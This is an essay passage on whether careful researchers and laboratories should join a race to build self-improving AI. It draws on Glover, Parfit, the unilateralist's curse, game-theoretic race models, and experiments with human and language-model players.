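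### Glover on making no difference

Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, also begins with a weapons scientist. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover is reluctant to accept this as a justification, because a hired killer could say the same. But he is sympathetic to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong, so he can't dismiss an act's lack of consequences as irrelevant. He argues instead that people are usually wrong to think their acts have no consequences.

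One common mistake is to treat a very small effect as no effect. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit thinks he has harmed nobody, but the villagers have again lost all their lunches. Glover concludes that if 100 acts together do a noticeable harm, each does a hundredth of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

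Much of AI research works like the bean example. Suppose that 1,000 researchers contribute equally to bringing a dangerous technology forward by five years. Each has brought it forward by a little under two days, a small change that still leaves the whole world less time to prepare.

The principle doesn't help if somebody else would have done exactly the same work, because then the researcher's two days would have been lost anyway. For these cases Glover looks for side effects. A scientist who turns down the weapons job could do something more useful, which the person who takes it instead might not have done. Accepting the job raises the standing of weapons research among colleagues who respect him, while refusing on principle lowers it a little and lets him campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts while secretly planning to work slowly, he has to deceive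 people every day, and Glover doubts that most people can confine such dishonesty to one part of their lives.

Glover admits that these effects may be too weak to settle the matter for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, which is roughly George's situation. They are much stronger for someone famous. Glover's example is Bertrand Russell, whose refusal to go along with everyone else would have mattered a great deal. Clune, a well-known researcher who advises governments, is closer to Russell than to George. Other people would have noticed if he had publicly refused to work on self-improving AI, and his decision to found a company presumably influenced them too.

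Side effects can also reinforce themselves, in what Glover calls spirals. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. A small political party that wins a few more votes looks more worth voting for at the next election. If every two researchers who join a new field attract one more on average, then one decision to join eventually adds an average of two researchers (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). Glover warns that nobody can predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will go. Spirals probably matter most in small fields, such as AI-GAs in 2019.

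Glover is less sympathetic to people who refuse only to preserve their own moral purity. He discusses another of Williams's examples, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Glover could admire a visitor who simply couldn't bring himself to do it. He is much less impressed by one who cites Williams and says he must preserve his integrity at the cost of nineteen lives. By the same reasoning, an AI researcher who was sure that joining would make disaster less likely would need a better reason to stay out than not wanting to be involved.

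### Parfit on what people do together

A group can be irreplaceable even when each of its members is replaceable. Suppose a laboratory has ten posts and twelve qualified applicants. Each can truthfully say, "If I refuse, someone else will take my place." But if three refuse, one post stays empty, and if all twelve refuse, the laboratory can't open.

Glover doesn't think it helps to respond by asking what would happen if everyone refused such a job, or if everyone accepted. He cites the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a full description of the act must mention that a replacement is waiting. The question then becomes what would happen if everyone took such jobs *when someone equally qualified would otherwise take them*, and the answer is again that it would make no difference.

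In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) accepts that an act harms people only if they would have been better off without it, but argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that together harm people. In his simplest case, two gunmen shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Each can say that the victim would have died anyway. If only the effects of single acts counted, neither gunman would have done anything wrong, which is absurd.

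The same goes for two AI companies that could each cause a catastrophe alone and that each continue because the other would. On Parfit's view, that reason can't excuse them both.

But Parfit also describes a case that supports the careful builder. X tricks someone into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save another person's life, but only by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man at once and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it, because X alone doomed the victim and Y's act saves a life. He distinguishes this case from that of the gunmen by saying that the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. That group includes both gunmen in their case, but only X in the poisoning.

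A careful laboratory would like to be Y. It can plausibly claim to be Y if a reckless developer will build the technology regardless and the careful laboratory's work would save people who would otherwise die. The claim is much weaker if the reckless developer is continuing only because the careful laboratory is. If every company is building because the others are, no single company is in X's position, and the smallest group that could prevent the harm is all of them. Each company is then in the same position as the gunmen, however sincerely it regrets the situation.

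This assumes that the companies are together doing harm. If self-improving AI turns out well, they will together have done enormous good, and Parfit's principle applies to benefits too. His argument therefore shows only that if building AI is wrong, being replaceable doesn't make it right.

Parfit also thinks people should ask whether they belong to a group that could do better by acting together, and whether they could persuade the group to do so. One solution he suggests is a conditional promise, in which each person agrees to hold back if everyone else does. A careful builder who believes the "better us than others" argument has good reason to offer such a promise, since the argument no longer applies once the others have stopped. Parfit warns that unanimity is hard to get in a large group. A handful of leading AI developers might have a better chance.

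Replaceability can also be a reason to do something else. In another of Parfit's cases, four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform, and five are available. If one of the five could save ten other people elsewhere, that person should go, because the miners will be saved anyway. MacAskill (2014) argues that making a difference is often the dominant consideration in choosing a career. A careful researcher who is easy to replace as a builder of AI, but hard to replace as a safety researcher or government adviser, should probably not be building AI. To resist this conclusion, advocates have to argue that the researcher is so much more careful than other people that a replacement would be considerably worse.

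Nobody knows exactly how replaceable they are. Parfit argues that a small chance of making a difference still counts when the stakes are very high. His example is nuclear engineers, who would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. A one-in-a-million chance of causing the deaths of eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so even an AI researcher who is almost certainly replaceable can't treat the remaining chance of making a difference as zero. The same reasoning applies to a small chance of preventing the catastrophe, so we can't tell which side it supports without estimating which chance is larger.

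### The unilateralist's curse

Researchers also disagree about whether the work is too dangerous to do. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines what happens when several groups that want only what is best for everyone each decide independently whether to do something risky.

Suppose that a project is in fact too dangerous, and that each group has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. If there are N groups and their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

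P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each group independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 10% with one group, about 65% with ten (1 − 0.9^10), and about 88% with twenty. With ten or twenty groups, the project will probably go ahead even though nobody is greedy or careless, because the most optimistic group can decide for everyone.

The same thing happens at auctions. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes the "winner's curse", in which the winning bidder may well have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less.

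This gives some support to the inevitability premise. If ten capable groups will each consider building self-improving AI, it's unsafe to rely on all ten deciding not to. But it is also a warning to any group that goes ahead, because groups that underrate the danger are more likely to go ahead than groups that overrate it. A group that is willing to build something most of its peers have refused to build has evidence that it is mistaken.

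How much evidence another group's disagreement provides depends on how good everyone's judgement is. Suppose a project is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each group independently judges correctly 90% of the time. A group that judges the project safe should be 90% confident that it is. If the group then learns that one equally good group disagrees, its confidence should fall to 50%. If two disagree, it should fall to 10%.

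Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious a group should be when it can't consult the others. They assume that the values of possible projects average zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and that each group's estimate has a typical error of 1. A group acting alone should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. If two groups could act, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least 0.54, and if four could, only if it is at least 1. Each group should judge the project's value on the assumption that it is the most optimistic group.

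If the groups can communicate, they could pool their evidence or take a vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who lose the vote "comply in action, defy in thought". They also point out that it is hard to decide who should vote, because some people never learned to build the technology only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. This is particularly awkward for AI, since a vote among the leading laboratories would leave out most of the people who stayed away because they were worried.

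The curse can also prevent restraint when a pause works only if every laboratory joins. Suppose a pause would be good, and each of ten laboratories has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. Even if all ten want only what is best for the world, there is a 65% chance that at least one refuses and the pause fails.

These figures are only a rough guide, because AI laboratories read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their mistakes are not independent. If all ten groups always made the same mistakes, the chance that any of them went ahead would be only 10%. But laboratories also share strong commercial reasons to think their work is safe, which probably raises p for all of them. At p = 30%, with independent mistakes, the chance that at least one of ten goes ahead is 97%.

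Careful builders have a more serious reply, which is to reject Bostrom and colleagues' assumption that a project is equally good or bad whoever carries it out. Carlsmith does not obviously underrate the danger, since he thinks the technology has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, but he thinks he can help by working inside a laboratory. That is an estimate too, and people can get it wrong in either direction. If many worried researchers each estimate how much good they would do inside a laboratory, those who overestimate it most will be the most eager to join.

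Another objection is that unilateral action has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people whom most of their contemporaries opposed, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among colleagues who had access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that a bias towards acting alone was useful when scholars were far too deferential, but that modern science already rewards originality and being first. One of their examples of failure is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. The rabbits became one of the country's worst pests. Someone can reasonably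 admire mavericks in general and still want more caution about actions that nobody can undo.

### Judging one's own carefulness

The "better us than others" argument depends on its advocates being more careful than whoever would take their place. Usually the advocates make that judgement themselves, and almost any competitor could say the same, though they can't all be the most careful. OpenAI's founders said they would be more careful than Google, and several people who later left OpenAI said they would be more careful than OpenAI.

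Even if everyone is sincere, an outsider learns very little from a laboratory calling itself careful. Suppose that 95% of careful laboratories and 85% of careless ones would call themselves careful. An outsider who initially gave a laboratory a 50% chance of being careful should raise that to about 53% after hearing the claim.

Publicly worrying about AI doesn't distinguish the laboratories much either. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed an open letter in July warning that AI development could outrun human control. The signatories included senior people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and most of them continued their work. Well-informed people who fear the technology also disagree about whether to help build it. Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, resigned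 in September and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend), said Coxon was right about the danger but stayed at the company.

People inside a company know more than outsiders, but they also have more reason to deceive themselves. Carlsmith accepted shares in Anthropic, although he acknowledges that a decision in favour of safety, such as dropping out of the race, could cost shareholders a lot of money. He says he may give the shares up later. An Anthropic employee commenting on his post says they don't notice their shares affecting their judgement when they argue internally for things that would cost the company money. Another commenter replies that not noticing an influence is poor evidence that it isn't there. The employee accepts that outsiders have reason to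 doubt them, and thinks that friends, colleagues and a high-status job are probably stronger sources of bias than the shares. If so, giving up shares would remove only a small part of the bias.

A better way to judge a company would be by what its involvement has achieved. Britain sold weapons to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen. Ministers argued that the sales gave them influence, which they used to encourage the Saudis to obey the laws of war, and implied that another supplier would care less. In *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*, Christensen allows that this argument might justify some arms sales. He concludes that it did not justify these, because Britain had not plausibly done enough good with its influence to make up for the harm.

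He also shows that the answer depends on what would have happened if Britain had stopped selling. Another country might have taken over and gained similar influence, the Saudis might have fought on with nobody restraining them, or they might have been unable to fight as brutally. Britain's involvement would look best in the second case and worst in the third. AI companies that call themselves the careful alternative seldom say what they think would have happened without them. An equally careful laboratory might have taken their place, or a reckless one, or perhaps nobody for several years.

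### What careful builders can reply

Some organisations are more careful than others, and outsiders can sometimes tell which. Wisor's example is Talisman, a Canadian company with a stake in an oil consortium in Sudan whose revenue helped the government fight a brutal civil war. A human rights campaign pushed Talisman to sell its stake to a worse owner, an Indian company that was less sensitive to such pressure and less likely to insist on good labour and environmental standards. The Canadian government, which had regularly pressed Sudan over human rights, also lost influence.

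This is a good argument against assuming that abstention is always harmless. It works better for an existing laboratory than for one somebody is thinking of founding. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, many of its researchers and much of its computing power would probably go to its competitors, just as Talisman's stake went to another company. A laboratory that hasn't opened has no researchers or computing power to pass on. Its founders may be working elsewhere, and some of them might otherwise have gone into universities or safety research.

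Uncertainty about the replacement doesn't make the argument worthless. Wisor recommends giving it less weight the less likely a worse replacement is, and the smaller the difference would be. A modest chance of a terrible replacement could still justify joining, but a modest chance that the newcomer will make things much worse must also count against joining.

Careful insiders may also influence what gets built first, even if they can't change when the most powerful systems arrive. George might have persuaded his laboratory to work on gas masks before new gases. Carlsmith's job is to help decide what values Claude should have, and somebody with different views could have made different choices. Clune could prioritize open-ended methods of finding dangerous flaws. I think this is the strongest reply for people in particular jobs, but it needs evidence that the employer takes their advice even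 when following it is expensive.

An insider also has to know when to leave. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if nobody else does. A commenter on his post quotes an interview in which Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, discusses when he would stop. Karnofsky said he would want no part in a system that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend mostly on whether stopping would persuade governments or other companies to act. Someone who follows this rule could keep building a potentially extremely dangerous system as long as the other companies seemed unlikely to stop.

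## Does joining a race make it safer or faster? Mathematical models

If a careful laboratory enters a race and wins, its precautions apply to the winning system. Whether or not it wins, its presence may make the other laboratories more or less cautious. Step 4 of the "better us than others" argument requires that this effect on other laboratories does no serious harm. Several researchers have studied the effect with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

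### The first model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the earliest formal model. In it, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

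Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e. The cost is ε/n, because the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway and now does so with a slightly more dangerous system. The two balance when

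s = µ / (e × n),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. It grows with the number of teams because a team's own corner-cutting matters only if that team wins, and in a crowded race each team seldom expects to.

They also work out what happens if teams know their own capabilities, or everybody's. With µ = 2, their formulas give the following risks of disaster:

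| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely. Less obviously, information about capabilities can too, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader who can see a close rival has a reason to cut precautions. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers effectively didn't know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now compare their models on public benchmarks within days of a release, which puts them closer to the riskier columns.

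Extra teams generally raise the risk, but they reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. This happens because only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to change the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. They think splitting teams up would be useful only in very specific situations. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence each added a team to the race instead.

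Those founders can reasonably reply that this model includes the harm from an extra competitor but leaves out the benefit a careful founder hopes to bring. All the teams in the model have the same enmity and respond to the same incentives, so none is more careful by temperament than the others. A team that didn't mind at all who succeeded would take full precautions, but the model doesn't allow for one such team among several hostile ones.

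The number of teams is also fixed from the start, and one of them always builds the AI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the model leaves out the incentives behind players' decisions to invest. The model can't be used to test whether the race was inevitable, because it gives teams no option to stay out.

### Two players who can each decide not to start

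At an event on AI safety in October 2026, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer heard some people describe recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a Prisoner's Dilemma and others object to the description. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, he tests the description with a game in which two players each choose whether to start RSI or decline. Starting RSI gives a player a benefit of 1 and gives the other player no benefit. Each RSI process also does expected damage r to both players.

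The result depends heavily on how the two risks combine. Conitzer first supposes that they add up, so two processes do damage of 2r. He then supposes that the second process adds no damage, as would be the case if RSI either always ends humanity or never does. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the game is the same for the other.

| Version | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
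|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up, r = 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| Risks add up, r = 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Risks add up, r = 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| Second adds no risk, r = 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

The first row is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by starting, whether the other starts (−1/2 rather than −3/4) or not (1/4 rather than 0), but if both start, both are worse off than if neither had. In the second row, the danger is small, and both players gain when both start. In the third, starting is worse for each player whatever the other does.

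The last row has two equilibria. In one, neither player has started and neither wants to be first. In the other, both have started and neither gains by stopping alone, because a player who stopped would lose the benefit and still face the danger. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other will help.

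With these payoffs, "someone will start anyway" is not a reason to start when the risks add up. Starting then changes a player's payoff by 1 − r whether or not the other player starts, so the player should start if r = 3/4 and shouldn't if r = 3/2.

If the second process adds no risk, starting gains 1 when the other player has started, but only 1 − r when the other player has not. Starting is worthwhile either way if r is below 1, so the decision depends on what the other player will do only when r is above 1. Of the cases Conitzer considers, "someone will start anyway" is therefore a good reason to start only where the danger is great and a second process adds nothing to it. He thinks this case is closer to the argument people actually give than the Prisoner's Dilemma is.

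Conitzer expects the truth to lie between his two assumptions. Suppose the second process adds k × r, where k is between 0 and 1. A player who is sure the other will start gains 1 − kr by joining in, so "they will do it anyway" is a good reason only if k is less than 1/r. The second process must therefore add less than two-thirds of the damage of the first if r = 3/2, and less than a tenth if r = 10. The more dangerous someone thinks RSI is, the more sure they need to be that joining in would add little to the danger.

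The decision also depends on how likely the other player is to start. With r = 3/2 and k = 0, starting is worthwhile if that probability is above one-third. If k is 1/2, the probability must be above two-thirds. A vague sense that somebody will probably start is not enough in the second case, and at higher values of r it isn't enough in the first case either.

Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the worse equilibrium, since not starting seems the natural default. He compares the players to two tenants of a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles. If the house is flammable and either tenant lights a large one, it will burn down, so a tenant whose neighbour is lighting candles anyway might as well enjoy some too. He suggests they might have got there gradually, by burning tiny, harmless candles for years until the shops sold only big ones. AI developers are similarly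 used to everyone pressing ahead. They also face no single, obvious decision to start, because AI already does part of the work of improving AI. Conitzer notes that people could make the decision clearer by agreeing on a red line.

Even in the last row, the player joins to get the benefit and makes nobody safer. That fits the cruder version of the argument, which omits step 3. The careful version requires a negative k, meaning that a second process reduces the total danger. A careful laboratory might achieve this by winning in place of a reckless one or by developing safety methods that its rivals adopt, but the game includes neither possibility.

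The payoffs also leave out everyone except the two players. When r is 1/4, each player gains 1/2 if both start, but a bystander who suffers the same damage and gets no benefit loses 1/2. Clune expects superintelligence to help cure diseases for everybody, so he would object that the benefits won't stay with the companies. If he is right, the bystander's payoff could be positive, but the bystander still has no say in whether anyone starts.

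### How bad the disaster has to be

Several other models describe when two competitors would both be willing to stop. The simplest is in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong. In this model, two sides can each build superintelligence or pause. If only one side builds, it causes a disaster with probability p and otherwise wins. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the risk of disaster is still p because only the first system matters.

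Suppose that winning is worth W and that a disaster is as bad as losing D. If the other side pauses, building is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is less than the zero from a mutual pause if

p > W / (W + D).

Above this threshold, the game has two equilibria and the players can sustain a pause. The threshold is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of disaster at 10% or more. If they think a disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, they should want to pause if they could be sure that everyone else would.

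A reader of the post objects that a powerful person who expects to die of old age without superintelligence, and to live almost forever with it, may not consider a disaster nine times as bad as success is good. The comment identifies a real weakness. p, W and D are the players' own estimates and values, so two people who agree about the probability of disaster can still disagree about which game they are playing.

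Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, reach a similar result for two countries. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build general AI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates still has a chance x of arriving first, with x below one-half. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if

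(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and otherwise it has two equilibria, one in which both accelerate and one in which neither does. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, acceleration is worth an extra 0.2 × 80 = 16, so mutual caution can hold once c exceeds 16.

They also consider countries that choose again every round until general AI arrives. If p is now the chance that it does not arrive in a given round, the net temptation to accelerate, (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, counts (1 − p)/p times as much as the ordinary returns each country earns in the meantime. That multiplier is one-ninth when p is 90%, but 1 when p is 50%. Cooperation is therefore easier while general AI seems far away, if the slower pace earns more in the meantime. This condition is doubtful for AI companies, because a company that improves its models faster usually sells more.

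Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion. In his model, two players already in a race must each decide when to deploy. A catastrophe would hit both equally, whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't deter either player. It only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions in which players deploy even though they expect the result to be worse than nothing. He doesn't expect smaller disasters to stop the race either, as long as the winner still takes nearly everything.

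Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues let each player decide whether to accelerate, while he takes the opponent's acceleration as given. Conitzer's last row contains both results. The size of the damage r determines a player's choice only if the other player has not started, because after that the damage is the same whether or not this player joins in. Tan's result therefore can't support the inevitability premise, because his model assumes it.

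Tan's result also depends on the risk being the same whoever leads. If one player is more careful, the two catastrophe terms differ and no longer cancel. His preferred remedies would help even without such a difference. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage to both players, and the other is to share enough of the prize that coming second is tolerable. A laboratory could share the prize on its own initiative by promising in advance to give away part of its winnings.

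### When self-interest would favour a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each choose once, without a second chance, whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins, and pausing carries none but makes winning less likely. Besides the gap in capability between the states, the result depends on three quantities:

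- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- C, the cost of losing control of the AI, where a safe win is worth 1.
- σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is small, even a slight lead almost guarantees victory.

If the other state pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1,

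where L is its chance of losing if both choose the same policy. For two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, this comes to about 1.6. A second formula gives the cost at which a state should pause even if the other races, which in this case is about 8.9.

Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, there are two equilibria, and each state will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Reducing the prize, W, from 1 to 0.7 makes pausing easier, lowering the thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty while keeping W at 1 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that isn't sure it could win has less reason to take the risk.

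A fourth possibility arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose that the leader would win 88% of the time if both states chose the same policy, and that C is 3. The same formulas imply that the leader should pause whatever the other state does, but that the state behind should race even if the leader pauses, because it has a good chance of winning only if it cuts corners. This should worry anyone who founds a laboratory to develop AI carefully, since a new laboratory usually starts from behind.

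Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more realistic because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They point to open letters, opinion polls, new government safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than they suggest. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their affiliation doesn't justify rejecting their algebra, but it is a reason to check it.

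The algebra is right, but the model overstates the value of a moratorium by assuming that if both states pause, one of them still ends up with superintelligence that is certain to be safe. A real moratorium would delay the benefits, perhaps for decades, and safety research might not succeed in that time. Someone who agrees with Clune about the lives superintelligence could save would consider this delay a major drawback.

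Roussel and colleagues list several other simplifications. Real states can change their policies, and could keep developing AI with somewhat more attention to safety rather than either racing or stopping. More than two countries may eventually be able to compete, which they expect would make a moratorium harder to sustain. States may misjudge how far ahead they are or disagree about the danger. A government also consists of many people with their own aims, such as winning the next election, and a country that loses the race might build its own dangerous system afterwards. They don't model verification either, although a pause that depends on trust needs some way for each side to check the other.

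*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches much the same conclusion, starting from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival about to lose has a strong motive to attack first. They also argue that the race would increase the risk of losing control of the technology and could undermine liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a problem of trust rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

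In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a laboratory would break an agreement even if it were certain the others would keep it, so the agreement needs penalties. In the game with two equilibria, a laboratory has no reason to break the agreement if it can see that the others are keeping it. In both games, laboratories can race without misjudging the danger, which makes this a different problem from the unilateralist's curse.

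### A break-even calculation for a careful newcomer

These models mostly treat the competitors as equally careful, but the "better us than others" argument depends on some being more careful than others. A simpler calculation can include that difference. The numbers below are invented and only show how the factors combine.

Suppose that the risk of disaster is 30% if one of the existing laboratories gets to self-improving AI first, and 15% if a careful newcomer does. If the newcomer joins, it wins one time in five. Assuming that its entry changes nothing else, the total risk is

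0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 30% = 27%.

Joining has reduced the total risk by three percentage points. But another laboratory still wins four times out of five, so the total is sensitive to how the others react. If the newcomer's arrival makes them hurry, and the risk when one of them wins rises from 30% to 33.75%, the total is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 33.75% = 30%, the same as if the newcomer had stayed out. If their risk rises any further, the careful laboratory has made the world more dangerous by joining, even though its own risk is less than half theirs.

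In general, if the newcomer wins with probability w, and its own risk is lower than the others' by g percentage points, its entry is worthwhile only if it raises the others' risk by less than

w × g / (1 − w).

In the example, the margin is 0.2 × 15 / 0.8 = 3.75 points. It falls to about 0.8 points if the newcomer has only a one-in-twenty chance of winning. A small laboratory therefore has little margin for provoking its rivals, though it is also less likely to provoke them.

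Competition may also make the newcomer less careful. If it has to cut corners to keep its one-in-five chance, and this raises its own risk from 15% to 25%, the margin shrinks from 3.75 points to 1.25. A newcomer that recruits the most safety-minded people from other laboratories may also leave those laboratories less careful.

An earlier arrival date can also cancel the gain. Suppose each extra year of preparation would lower the risk by three percentage points, whoever wins. If the newcomer's research brings self-improving AI forward by a year, the total risk rises from 27% back to 30%, even if nobody cuts any precautions.

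In the same calculation, joining can also make the race much safer. If the newcomer develops safety methods that the others adopt, and their risk falls from 30% to 25%, the total risk falls to 23%, with most of the improvement coming from races the newcomer loses.

Game theory can't supply the numbers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with µ = 2 and e = 1, a sixth team adds between four and seven percentage points to the risk of disaster. That is more than the 3.75 points in the example, but it is a smaller proportional increase than the example's rise from 30% to 33.75%, because the risk starts at 60% or more. Either comparison would be a poor guide to how Recursive affects OpenAI. Estimating that effect would require knowing what OpenAI would have done without Recursive, which an equilibrium calculation can't show.

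### Experiments with human players

These models describe what rational players would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race for money online. Each participant ran an imaginary company that raced against one other participant's. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last.

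Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. So a winner who always chose Unsafe in the most dangerous version had a 90% chance of losing everything.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, which they measured separately, to predict their choices, and it didn't. Participants often chose Unsafe even in the most dangerous version.

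They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. When the two players were level and a participant had just played Safe, the participant's odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. People whose first choice was Unsafe also tended to choose Unsafe more often later.

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, participants who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When the participant had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

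The copying is relevant to step 4 because it suggests that one reckless competitor can make others reckless, and perhaps that a careful one can make them more cautious. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading it as cause and effect, since each choice depends on the whole history of the game. Every participant also faced a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. Participants couldn't choose whether or when to enter the race, as a founder must. Setbacks hurt only the player who suffered them, unlike the disaster Clune worries about, which would hurt everyone.

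In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and extended it to as many as five players. This would be an easy way to study the effect of adding a competitor, but the results are hard to interpret. Models that could recite the rules sometimes lost track of the state of the race, and describing the same game differently could change their later choices. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the pattern varied from model to model.

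### Talk of a race

Competitors react to what they think their rivals are doing, so talk about a race can have effects before anyone speeds up. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. They warn that the description could encourage cutting corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They also discuss what AI researchers could do about this, and suggest describing AI development in ways that encourage collaboration.

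Since then, talk of a race has become much more common. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who think this way might tolerate a greater than 10% risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable. A race would also leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

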